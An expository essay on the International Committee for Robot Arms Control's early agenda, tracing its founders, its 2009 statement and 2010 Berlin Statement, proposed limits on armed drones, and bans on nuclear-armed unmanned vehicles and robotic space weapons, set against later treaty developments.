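# ICRAC's early agenda: armed drones, nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles, and robotic space weapons

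## What ICRAC proposed in 2009 and 2010

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is an association of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and policy experts who want international limits on military robots. It is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Four academics founded ICRAC in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. It is best known for helping campaign for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. Its first programme was much broader. The founders also wanted limits on remotely operated armed vehicles, in which a person at a distance decides on each use of a weapon. They wanted to ban robotic weapons in space and nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles, meaning vehicles with no human operator on board.

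### Armed drones in 2009

When the founders met, war by remote control was growing fast and was still largely American. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, a volume of interviews from the Austrian defence ministry, reports that the US armed forces had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2001 and more than 7,000 in 2010 (John Canning and Dabringer, 2010). Most unmanned aircraft then flew surveillance, but the Predator and the larger Reaper also carried missiles, and their crews could attack people in Afghanistan from a base in Nevada. British pilots flew Reapers from the same base and had opened fire 84 times by April 2010, according to a freedom of information request cited in *Robot warfare* (Bowcott, 2010). Other countries were following. Noel Sharkey, one of ICRAC's founders, told Bowcott that more than 40 had military robot programmes.

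US planners also wanted machines that needed less human control. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2001 congressional mandate for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground vehicles by 2015. A Defense Department roadmap of December 2007 projected a further shift to unmanned vehicles up to 2032. Such plans favoured autonomy because an enemy can attack the satellite link on which a remote operator depends, and because a human decision takes time that a fast-moving system may not have. Remote operation also requires many support staff, as Sharkey (2009) noted. Military spokespeople insisted that robots would never kill on their own authority. In *Predators or Plowshares*, Sparrow (2009) doubted that the military could keep this promise once an opponent fielded machines that reacted faster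 than people.

### The founders

The four had read one another's papers and found that they had the same worry. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that three of the four met in Sheffield and the other joined electronically.

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, had worked on disarmament for 25 years, partly on sensors for checking whether states keep to peace agreements. His studies of military microsystems and nanotechnology had led him to very small robots and then to unmanned vehicles of every size. Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, had asked whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine should answer for a war crime by an autonomous robot, and found serious difficulties with each answer. In *Predators or Plowshares*, published a few months before the Sheffield meeting, he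 turned to the risk of war and argued outright for arms control. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and film-maker then at Rutgers University, had written on whether a war fought by robots could be just, and doubted that anyone could meaningfully punish a robot.

Sharkey was professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, and British television viewers knew him as a judge on *Robot Wars*. He had read all the US military plans for unmanned systems that he could get hold of, and he said in his interview for Dabringer's volume that they set "extreme alarm bells ringing". He objected first on engineering grounds, arguing that no artificial intelligence system could reliably tell a combatant from a civilian and that no computable measure existed for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires both judgements.

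Sharkey also mentioned in that interview that he was working on the idea of a "Committee for Robot Arms Control" and invited supporters to get in touch. He already saw that any treaty would have difficulty settling whether a cruise missile is an unmanned system. The US Defense Department's definition left out cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and torpedoes, but Altmann's covers all three because it includes any vehicle without a human operator on board.

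### The founding statement

In Sheffield, the four agreed on a text of less than a page, which ICRAC's *Mission Statement* reproduces. They called on the international community "to urgently commence a discussion about an arms control regime" and proposed that this discussion "should consider" five points. They did not draft a treaty, and the text contains no definitions, figures for range or payload, or inspection scheme.

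The first point is the potential of military robots "to lower the threshold of armed conflict". ICRAC presents this as a danger for states to examine but proposes no specific measure. Sparrow had argued that a government risks less politically by going to war when few of its own soldiers are in danger, and that long-range unmanned forces can leave an opponent little time to judge whether an attack has begun.

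The second is a prohibition on the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems. It is the only one to which the founders added a moral principle, that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

The third point concerns "man in the loop" systems, as remotely operated systems were then called. The founders asked for limits on their range, on the weapons they could carry and on stationing them "in postures threatening to other states". The fourth point would forbid states to put nuclear weapons on any unmanned system, and the fifth would prohibit robot space weapons, again from development onwards.

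Of the founders' proposals, only the prohibition of autonomous weapons depends on whether a human decides to fire. The others would apply even if humans controlled every drone, nuclear-armed aircraft and space weapon.

Most of the list had appeared before. Altmann and the American researcher Mark Gubrud recommended a general prohibition of armed unmanned vehicles in 2004, and Altmann repeated this in a 2006 book. As a fallback if states rejected the prohibition, they wanted bans on autonomous attack, very small vehicles, new types of nuclear-weapon carrier and space weapons. Three of these four bans correspond to points in ICRAC's statement. The point on remotely operated vehicles closely follows Sparrow's article, including its concern about deployment near other states' territory. The founders seem to have combined proposals that two of them had already made separately, and left out the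 general prohibition that Altmann would have preferred.

### Preventive arms control

Altmann's proposals are based on preventive arms control, in which states limit a military technology before they deploy it widely, often by restricting development and testing as well as use. At a London meeting in May 2010, summarised in British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), Altmann pointed to preventive elements in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the partial nuclear test ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

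To decide whether a new technology calls for such limits, Altmann uses three groups of criteria:

1. Does it endanger existing arms control and disarmament, or international law, including humanitarian law?
2. Does it endanger military stability, for instance by rewarding a surprise attack, speeding up an arms race or spreading weapons to more countries?
3. Does it endanger people, society or the environment, already in peacetime?

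A remotely operated drone whose operator is careful and obeys the law may do rather well on the humanitarian law criterion. Altmann grants that an operator can direct a drone's attack more precisely than artillery fire and can react to changes on the ground. But the same drone may not fit the categories of an older treaty, leading governments to quarrel over whether the treaty covers it. If two hostile fleets of such drones were at close quarters, each side would have a reason to shoot first, and a false signal could be enough to start the shooting. Criminals or terrorists might also get hold of the smaller models. Because a careful operator removes none of these dangers, the criteria lead to a longer list of demands than the question of who fires.

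The criteria point to dangers but include no rule for weighing a possible war in twenty years against a soldier's life saved now. Altmann judged that the dangers outweigh the military advantages. Someone who thinks war between well-armed states is unlikely could apply the same three groups of criteria and conclude that the case is weak.

The founders also acknowledged practical obstacles. Sparrow pointed out that a ban covering research would have to separate forbidden work from university projects on robot soccer and search and rescue. Two weapons with identical engines and sensors may have very different capabilities because they run different software, and engineers can develop that software in simulation, out of inspectors' sight. Altmann told the London meeting that agreements of this kind would need intrusive monitoring, which many states, including the US, might resist.

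### Motives and first responses

Altmann explained the founders' motives in an early 2010 interview, *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*. He cited the accelerating trend to arm unmanned vehicles, the number of non-combatants killed in US and British remote-control attacks, and the prospect that computers might soon decide whom to kill. He expected more dangers once the "US near-monopoly" of armed drones ended. The aim was to prevent an unconstrained arms race, and he hoped that some states would take the initiative.

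He had the broadest agenda of the founders, but he still called the problems of humanitarian law the "most pressing". He had in mind both the remote-controlled attacks already under way and future autonomous attacks. He thought it "at least as important" to make war less likely through preventive limits on armed unmanned vehicles in general.

Asked whether governments had responded, Altmann answered, "Not many up to now." ICRAC's members were regularly invited to conferences, some of them organised by or for the military, but most researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence had yet to take up the subject. Sparrow had more or less predicted the lack of government response in 2009. He wrote that the US was so far ahead that it had little incentive to negotiate, though he thought this might change over two or three decades as China, Russia and others caught up.

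The press reacted sooner. Popular Science's *No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space, Pleads New Robot Arms Control Committee* (2009) led with the nuclear and space bans, the parts of the programme that later drew the least notice. Its writer wondered whether the effort came "a bit late", given the thousands of unmanned vehicles already in use. This objection has some force against limits on remotely operated drones, since the time to prevent their use was passing. It has much less force against the ban on autonomous weapons, which the military was wary of using, according to the same article.

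The robotics blog BotJunkie called ICRAC "Well Intentioned But Kinda Ridiculous" in a headline. According to Sauer's *ICRAC in the media* (2011), Sharkey replied and the blog's Evan Ackerman answered him. Sauer recommended the discussion but did not summarise the arguments.

### The Berlin Statement

ICRAC next held an expert workshop in Berlin, "Arms Control for Robots – Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems", with support from the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Bowcott lists academics, Red Cross representatives, military advisers, human rights lawyers, peace activists and opponents of the arms trade among the participants. This group was far more mixed than the four founders, and it produced a longer and more contested text.

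The Berlin Statement opens, like the founding statement, with a call for states to begin a discussion, but it goes further. After five statements of belief, the signatories declare an "urgent need" for an arms control regime and set out its contents in two lists. The regime "should prohibit" autonomous weapons, certain nuclear-armed systems and robotic space weapons. It "should restrict" the range, payload and endurance of remotely operated vehicles, the number that any state may field, and armed vehicles below a minimum size. The limits on small vehicles and on endurance revive ideas of Altmann's and Sparrow's that the founding statement had omitted. The Berlin Statement drops the explicit reference to a lower threshold of armed conflict and the phrase about threatening postures.

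ICRAC broadened its principle against machine decisions to cover injuring people as well as killing them, and starting a battle or a war. In a footnote, it conceded that negotiators would have to work out rigorous definitions, and it allowed for exceptions where automation "has long been customary" or where there is a compelling case for it to protect human life from immediate threats. These exceptions would seem to cover defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx, a shipboard gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming targets by itself.

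All ICRAC members endorsed the founding statement, but the Berlin Statement passed by majority vote. According to ICRAC's note above the text, participants disagreed about details of the wording and about "the underlying questions of ethics, policy, and political strategy", and some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people signed by name, including the four founders as well as Gubrud and Sauer. The note doesn't include a vote count, and participants voted on the text as a whole, so the Berlin Statement is poor evidence of expert agreement on any single item, such as a ban on space weapons.

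ICRAC's website dates the endorsement to October 2010, but the text is from September. Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots* (2010), the funder's page on the workshop, gives the dates as 20–22 September, as does Bowcott. Marchant and colleagues cite the statement under the date of 22 September. *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), a Moral Machines blog post of 25 September, quotes all five beliefs word for word and places the workshop in "this past week". A New York Times report of 27 November, which ICRAC excerpted, also dates the meeting too late, placing it in the previous month. The founders recalled in 2013 that participants first voted and "then" signed, so some signatures may have arrived in October, but this is a guess.

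Sharkey was pleased with the result. He conceded that there was not consensus on every issue, but reported agreement that states must act to prevent the indiscriminate use of armed robots. *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* (2010), a scornful article in The Register, reported his remarks and joked that US drone strikes would now surely cease. It also quoted the announcement, which gave two examples of what the majority wanted: a prohibition on developing autonomous weapons further, and restrictions on drones for uses such as "targeted killings in sovereign territories not at war". The second example loosely paraphrases the Berlin Statement, which doesn't mention targeted killing. The closest passage in the statement expresses the belief that using an uncrewed vehicle gives no right to violate another state's sovereignty. The statement does list restrictions on the range,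 payload and endurance of drones, and on how many a state may own.

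## Limits on remotely operated armed vehicles

The founders' argument for limiting drones under human control comes mainly from Sparrow. He granted that drones keep soldiers out of danger and that their live video can make attacks more discriminating, but he worried that if every state pursued these advantages without restraint, all of them could end up worse off than if none had begun. He also accepted that operators may find it easier to kill people whom they know only as pixels on a screen. He concluded that remote killing does not in itself justify arms control, because societies tolerate battleships shelling coasts from miles offshore and B-52s bombing whole areas, where the crews have hardly more contact with the people they kill.

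### From fewer casualties to accidental war

Sparrow thought the US wanted unmanned weapons partly to save its soldiers' lives, which he called admirable, and partly because its leaders believed the public would not tolerate many casualties. That belief restrains governments, but the restraint weakens if a force consists mainly of machines, and going to war becomes politically easier.

Goxho (2026), in a policy brief for the Egmont Institute, argues that remote warfare became the main Western way of fighting after Iraq and Afghanistan because it let governments intervene without the political consequences of losing soldiers, and that the same calculation still leads states to choose drones over ground troops. This supports Sparrow on motive. It doesn't show how many interventions would not have happened without drones, because a government without them can send manned bombers or pay local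 forces to fight, and Goxho's definition of remote warfare also includes proxies and partner forces.

Predator crews work in shifts, so the aircraft can operate almost continuously, landing only for fuel and maintenance. In 2009 US researchers were already working on refuelling drones in flight. Sparrow inferred that a state could one day keep armed aircraft, boats and submarines permanently just outside a rival's airspace and territorial waters, which he called "loitering".

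Loitering reduces the time in which the rival can work out what is happening. A simple formula gives the scale:

warning time = distance ÷ speed

A drone flying at 300 km/h would take 10 minutes to arrive from 50 km away and 100 minutes from 500 km away (these round figures are illustrative and not Sparrow's). The defender would have that much warning only if it detected the attack as soon as it started. The problem is how close drones could be kept to a border, rather than their speed. A manned fighter flying at 900 km/h would cover 500 km in about 33 minutes, but an air force cannot easily keep manned fighters 50 km from a border day and night for months. It might be able to do so with drones, and two rivals would then normally have only 10 minutes' warning of an attack.

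A government has those ten minutes to decide whether it is seeing an attack, a patrol or a navigation error. Sparrow expected it to mobilise early as a precaution, which he thought made war by mistake more likely. He also expected rivals to send their own drones to shadow those on patrol, so that hostile forces would meet more often in peacetime and any accident could escalate.

Experience since then has weakened the loitering part of the argument, at least for the aircraft Sparrow had in mind. Large drones are easy to shoot down. According to a 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, the US had reportedly lost at least 45 Reapers in operations against Iran by mid-August, although Iran's air defences were limited. A squadron of Reapers circling off a well-armed country would be poorly suited to a surprise attack. But attackers have found ways to cut the warning even further. SIPRI's *Proliferation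 and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a yearbook chapter on the events of 2025, mentions operations that launched attack drones at strategic targets from inside the adversary's territory, which leaves almost no distance to cover and almost no warning.

### Sparrow's proposals and the Berlin list

Sparrow wanted states to begin by limiting the range of unmanned weapons and the length of their missions, so that the weapons could not loiter. He expected states to refuse, because range and endurance are much of what attracts militaries to drones. In that case, he thought, states should agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from other countries' territory in peacetime. At a minimum, they should limit the destructive power of the weapons on long-range drones, so that no country would have to fear a crippling first strike.

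Of these, the rule on distance seems to fit his argument best, though it was not his first choice. A range limit adds little warning between neighbours, because a drone with a range of 300 km can still wait 50 km from the border if its base is close by. Moving the drone back to 500 km lengthens the warning in the illustration from 10 minutes to 100, whatever its range. But the rule would be hard to apply, because many rivals do not have 500 km to spare between them.

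The Berlin Statement contains no such rule. Its four restrictions all apply to the vehicles themselves, covering range and payload, endurance, numbers and minimum size, and it gives no figure for any of them. States were to limit numbers "by class and capability". ICRAC's restriction on the smallest armed vehicles covered their development and acquisition as well as their deployment.

### Altmann's ceilings

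Altmann gave figures in a detailed 2013 proposal, which ICRAC (2013) summarised on its website. He still thought a complete ban on new armed unmanned vehicles would be best, because they were starting another arms race, making war more likely, endangering humanitarian law and offering new tools to terrorists. Under such a ban, states would keep their existing cruise and ballistic missiles and older automatic weapons such as torpedoes and close-range ship defences. Unarmed reconnaissance drones would remain legal. Inspectors would check that aircraft had no bomb bays or attachment points for weapons, that ground vehicles and boats had no machine guns, and that nobody was testing weapon release or training for it.

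For most countries such a ban would have been fully preventive, since by Altmann's count only the US, Israel, Britain and Iran had deployed armed drones. These four would have had to give some up. But the US, Britain and Israel relied on drone attacks more every year, and he expected that Russia, China and other European members of NATO would then want to keep the option too. He had some hope that the withdrawal from Afghanistan, planned for 2014, would remove an urgent motive. He thought it more realistic that the US and Britain might accept a ban only after a long time, perhaps after a catastrophic attack. Participants in the Berlin workshop had settled for limits for similarly pragmatic reasons. Altmann helped draft the workshop's statement but still favoured the full ban.

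Altmann modelled the limits on the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which capped the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals. He wanted similar national ceilings for armed drones and ground robots in other regions, set low enough to keep the combined number of manned and unmanned weapons near CFE-type totals. Since governments would never trade a fighter for a model-sized drone, he suggested classes based on empty mass, divided at 100 and 1,000 kg for winged drones and ground vehicles and at 50 and 500 kg for helicopters. A state could own more light vehicles than full-sized ones, but only a few times as many, because large numbers of small drones could also enable a surprise attack.

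Altmann chose mass as the measure, rather than the range, payload and endurance of the Berlin list, because inspectors can weigh a drone on a portable scale, while the other three are harder to define and check. He would have added them later if stability required it. He proposed little for vehicles at sea, because armed unmanned boats were small and lightly armed, and he thought underwater vehicles belonged in a general agreement on navies, which would take a long time to negotiate.

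Altmann wanted to prohibit all unmanned vehicles smaller than 0.2–0.5 m, armed or unarmed, military or civilian, with narrow exceptions for work such as searching collapsed buildings. He included unarmed vehicles because someone could arm them without any visible change, and because they would make ideal weapons for terrorists. This part of the scheme has aged worst, because camera drones of about that size are now ordinary consumer goods.

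States would declare their vehicle types and holdings, which satellites and agreed overflights would provide a first check on. Inspectors could then visit bases, test ranges and training grounds, including sites with unarmed vehicles that resembled armed ones, and could demand access to civilian sites at short notice. To show that a person had controlled each attack, states would record the sensor, communication and control data and give them to the International Committee of the Red Cross on request, an idea Asaro had presented in Berlin.

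### Three vehicles under the rules

Altmann also asked how far existing rules covered armed unmanned vehicles. Besides the CFE Treaty, the most important was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a politically binding arrangement among exporters of missiles and drones. Its Category I includes any unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and members should export such aircraft only in rare cases. Category II includes drones with the same range but a smaller payload, which members may export after weighing the risk of misuse.

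| Vehicle | CFE Treaty | MTCR | Altmann's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large winged drone, armed, carrying 500 kg over 300 km, empty mass above 1,000 kg | Counts as one combat aircraft | Category I | Heaviest class of armed drone, under a national ceiling |
| Armed quadcopter weighing a few kilograms, range of a few kilometres | Counts as one attack helicopter, read literally | Outside the regime | Lightest helicopter class, or a ban if it is below the minimum size |
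| Armed ground robot of 5 tonnes | No limit | Outside the regime | Heaviest class of ground robot, under a national ceiling |

The large drone counts as a combat aircraft because the CFE negotiators foresaw unmanned weapons and deliberately wrote definitions that do not depend on a crew. The definitions of aircraft and helicopters do not mention mass either, so a country at its ceiling would have to scrap a full-sized attack helicopter to make room for the quadcopter. Altmann expected governments to demand a separate category instead, perhaps with ceilings in the tens of thousands.

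The CFE Treaty defines a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and having a gun of at least 75 mm. A lighter category with the same minimum calibre begins at 6 tonnes. A 5-tonne robot falls outside both categories, even with such a gun, so a state could deploy any number of them. Altmann wanted new CFE categories for lighter robots with a cannon, and perhaps for those with a heavy machine gun.

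The treaty applied only in Europe. The US and Britain used their Predators and Reapers in the Middle East, so they never declared them.

### Could anyone enforce such limits?

Counting has worked for large weapons. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025), the parties had destroyed some 60,000 tanks, artillery pieces, aircraft and other heavy weapons by the mid-1990s, and inspections gave them some trust in one another's figures. It is doubtful that inspectors could do the same for drones. JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2021), from a military research centre linked to NATO, explains that a tank is easy to recognise, but a drone's owner can remove its weapon mounts and targeting software and put them back later, so an inspection shows only how the drone is configured that day. Civilian drones now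 carry heavy loads too, so payload no longer indicates a military purpose. Inspectors would need to examine the software, which states are unlikely to allow, and do so for very many machines.

This is a strong objection to Altmann's ceilings for light drones, a much weaker one to ceilings for the largest drones, and weakest against a rule about distance from borders. JAPCC suggests rules on where and how states may use unmanned weapons, since such rules avoid the question of what is civilian and what is military. It concedes that nobody has a proven way to verify them. For large aircraft near a border, though, the neighbour's radar could presumably provide some of the verification.

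Cheap civilian parts are a more serious obstacle. In *Controlling Robots*, written for an Israeli security institute, Antebi called ICRAC's reservations "legitimate but problematic". Antebi argued that anyone with a credit card could already buy an unmanned aircraft without supervision, and that someone working at home could assemble from purchased parts a machine that export regimes would not let a company sell. Restricting the military while leaving civilian development unrestricted would therefore achieve little. Altmann had an answer to part of this. He expected armed groups to obtain their more advanced drones from states, so limits among states would do much to keep such drones from them. That remains plausible for large aircraft, but it has proved wrong for small ones because armed groups now adapt commercial models.

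Export controls avoid some of these problems because officials can check a sale more easily than an arsenal. But they restrict only what other countries can buy, leaving producers free to arm themselves and their allies. Altmann thought export controls could delay the spread of armed drones but were not a sustainable solution. Each member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also decides on its own exports, and several important producers, including China, Israel and Iran, had never joined, although China and Israel had promised to follow its rules.

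### The CFE Treaty and the MTCR today

Altmann asked states to revive the CFE Treaty "urgently" because Russia had stopped implementing it in 2007, but the treaty later collapsed. Graef recounts in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that Vladimir Putin signed a law on withdrawal in May 2023, and the withdrawal took effect on 7 November. NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty in response, and Belarus later gave notice of suspension too, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Suspension does not terminate the treaty, and the German Federal Foreign Office maintains that the parties could in principle apply it again if Russia changed its conduct. Germany also intends to keep to its national ceilings. If it still uses the treaty's definitions, those ceilings cover the armed Heron TP drones that it has begun to station at home, and would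 be one of the few surviving limits of the kind that Altmann wanted.

The MTCR remains in place, but the US has twice loosened how it applies the drone rules. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat selected Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption against exporting them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk as examples of such aircraft. The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighters. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this would make it possible for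 Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The CFE negotiators had also classed armed drones with manned combat aircraft, but to limit the numbers of both.

Sparrow had expected the US to become more interested in arms control as other countries caught up. So far the opposite has happened. A US official told Reuters that the 2025 policy would make the country "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, arguing that the targeted spread of American drones and missiles is part of the solution and that the regime needs more radical reform. However, Sparrow allowed two or three decades for US interest to grow, and he had in mind foreign armed drones off the American coast, which would worry the US government more than lost sales do.

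### How far armed drones have spread

The group Drone Wars UK keeps a list of states with armed drones of the Predator type, which fly at medium altitude for many hours. Its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) put the number at 48 in March 2025. The November 2026 update, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), lists 54 and names eight more that are close to acquiring them. A few entries are uncertain. Turkish forces may be flying the drones in Somalia, and Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its own from service. Turkey has become the main exporter and has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021.

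These figures exclude one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets. A broader count by the Australian Army Research Centre lists 118 countries with armed military drones, up from three in 2010. SIPRI notes that one-way drones increasingly resemble short-range missiles, which makes them even harder to fit into existing categories.

Ground robots are well behind aerial drones, as Altmann predicted. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that in Ukraine they mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and that efforts to arm them have remained limited. Limits on armed ground robots would therefore still be partly preventive.

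### Who still wants limits?

Governments are negotiating about autonomous weapons rather than remotely operated ones. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) concerns weapons with little or no human oversight, as does the joint appeal by the UN and the Red Cross that Keaten reported in August. The two categories are sometimes confused. Times of Oman's *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones* (2026) paraphrases the UN's human rights chief as calling in June for regulation of autonomous weapons systems "such as drones", although a person still controls many of the drones in use. SIPRI confirms that no binding instrument deals specifically with armed drones.

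Campaigners still address remotely operated drones, even though the campaign against autonomous weapons left them out. In October 2026, 85 civil society organisations addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in Article 36's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2026). They cited a UN report that drone attacks had increased by some 4,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024, and repeated a Red Cross warning that distance should not lower the threshold for using force, which was Sparrow's concern in 2009. Their demands differ from his. They want states to condemn extrajudicial killings by drone, keep armed drones away from police forces and private military companies, publish data on civilian harm and tighten export controls, but they do not ask for limits on range, endurance or numbers. They also ask the committee to begin a policy process on new international standards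 for drones, where a state could propose such limits.

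## Bans on nuclear-armed unmanned vehicles and robotic space weapons

In 2009, ICRAC's founders called for a ban on "arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons". Taken literally, the ban would have covered most of the world's nuclear forces, because intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched missiles and the cruise missiles carried by bombers all fly without a crew. It would have left little besides the bombs that piloted aircraft drop. Britain, which kept all its nuclear warheads for submarine-launched missiles, would have had to give up all its nuclear weapons.

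This reading assumes Altmann's broad definition of an unmanned vehicle. Under the Pentagon's definition, which excludes missiles and torpedoes, the same sentence would have affected no weapon known to be in service, since no country was known to have a nuclear-armed drone. Governments that accepted the ban without defining "unmanned vehicle" could have disagreed about whether it abolished their nuclear arsenals.

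### From "unmanned systems" to "new kinds"

The founders probably intended neither result. In 2004, Altmann and Gubrud had suggested a fallback ban that covered only new types of carrier, but the founders seem to have lost that qualification when they condensed their ideas into a single line. ICRAC restored it a year later in Berlin, where the majority voted to prohibit "arming new kinds of autonomous or tele-operated systems with nuclear weapons". The July 2014 version, given in *ICRAC's new mission statement* (Sauer, 2014), proposes a ban on "new kinds of unmanned nuclear weapons delivery systems".

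The 2014 wording avoids the question of whether a ballistic missile is autonomous, tele-operated or neither. Lawyers could argue at length about that, because the missile follows a programmed path to a target that people have chosen, but it is certainly unmanned.

The wording is still weak because none of these texts defines "new". New START, the US-Russian treaty of April 2010 on long-range nuclear forces, had the same gap. It let either party raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission but did not define the term. Altmann's 2013 proposal is more specific. States would reduce their existing ballistic and cruise missiles through nuclear disarmament, introduce no new kinds of unmanned carrier and never replace crewed bombers with unmanned ones. He wanted the US and Russia to write these rules into the successor to New START, and the other nuclear-armed states to accept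 them by joining disarmament treaties at an early stage.

### Treaties, surprise and short warning

Altmann's first concern was the existing treaties limiting nuclear weapons. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the US and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. He expected that a country introducing a nuclear drone with such a range would claim the drone was not a cruise missile. He also doubted that the US and Russia would keep to the treaty for long if countries outside it built such drones.

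The dispute he foresaw did occur, but over drones with conventional weapons. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and Russia argued that American armed drones fitted this definition. The US replied that a drone, unlike a missile, returns and flies again. The treaty ended for a different reason. The US withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

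New START capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and covered long-range ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. It allowed new types of these if their owner notified the other side and exhibited them. Altmann feared that nuclear drones would undermine the treaty's rules on bombers and cruise missiles, and that vehicles gliding through the atmosphere for much of their flight would undermine its rules on ballistic missiles. The treaty worked better for gliders than he expected. Russia's Avangard glider rides on an intercontinental missile that New START already covered, and Russia showed the glider to American inspectors in 2019.

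His other reasons concern stability. Some drones could fly deep into a country with little chance of detection, which suits a surprise attack, and a government might send them on riskier missions because it had no crew to lose. If they carried nuclear weapons, the other side would have a stronger motive to act early. In his 2010 interview, Altmann added that autonomous systems would create many new ways for a war to start by accident, possibly escalating to nuclear war. He also wanted to prohibit craft that travel partly through the atmosphere and partly through space, since they could cover very long distances quickly. He thought states might agree to this because such craft would be expensive and achieve little with conventional weapons.

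The stability arguments against new carriers largely apply to existing ones too. A ballistic missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, and a stealthy cruise missile may give no warning. Altmann proposes eliminating these as well, but more slowly. His ban on new kinds of carriers is best understood as a way to keep the problem from growing while disarmament proceeds, and it loses much of its purpose if disarmament stalls.

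### Bombers without a crew

The rule on bombers covers a real possibility. American defence writers were discussing unmanned nuclear bombers by 2009, and the US Air Force later designed its new B-21 to allow for flight with or without a crew. It has flown the aircraft with a crew since the first flight in November 2023. General Robin Rand, who then commanded the bomber force, said in 2016 that he liked having a person in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions. But this is a preference within the Air Force. No treaty requires a crew, and even New START would have allowed an unmanned bomber.

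A good argument for keeping crews on nuclear bombers is that, if communications fail, the people on board can still judge whether something has gone wrong and turn back. An unmanned bomber would have to follow a preset instruction to continue or abandon the mission. Altmann thought every remotely controlled weapon should destroy itself when it lost contact. An air force would be unlikely to accept that for nuclear bombers, because an enemy could then destroy the fleet by jamming its radio links.

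However, a crew is an advantage only until it releases a weapon. If a crewed bomber launches a cruise missile 1,000 km from its target, the crew cannot correct a mistake during the missile's flight.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia has developed two unmanned vehicles for carrying nuclear weapons that come close to what the 2010 and 2014 texts were meant to prevent. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor, which is supposed to let it fly low for thousands of miles and avoid radar and missile defences. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) cites a count of at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes. An explosion during a test in 2019 killed five people. The first successful long flight appears to have taken place on 21 October 2025, and Russia's chief of staff said it covered 14,000 km in about 15 hours.

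Poseidon travels under water. According to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese article relaying reports from the Russian newspaper Izvestia, it is about 20 m long and 2 m across, and its reactor can probably drive it at 110–130 km/h. Putin announced a successful test on 29 October 2025 and declared both weapons ready for deployment that November, but Cole notes that little independent information exists about their status. Poseidon tests continue, and the Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry it, has been in sea trials since August 2026. Russian experts expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

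Sources differ on what to call Poseidon. The Chinese headline uses "torpedo", but the text below it uses "unmanned underwater vehicle". *Под шум боя* (Горбунов, 2026), written for Izvestia, calls it a naval drone. The American arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis was already using "underwater drone" in November 2015, in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *Putin’s wonder weapons*. The name would matter in a treaty that used the Pentagon's definition, which excludes torpedoes.

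| Carrier | Pentagon definition | 2009 wording, with Altmann's definition | 2010 and 2014 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ballistic missile | Not an unmanned vehicle | Banned | Allowed |
| Burevestnik | Not an unmanned vehicle, since it is a cruise missile | Banned | Banned if nuclear propulsion makes it a new kind |
| Poseidon | Depends on whether it is a torpedo | Banned | Probably banned |
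| Bomber flown without a crew | Unmanned vehicle | Banned | Banned |

Russia could object to the last column, because Soviet designers thought of a giant thermonuclear torpedo in the 1950s and cruise missiles are even older. A workable ban would have to list features, such as nuclear propulsion or unlimited range, instead of relying on the word "new".

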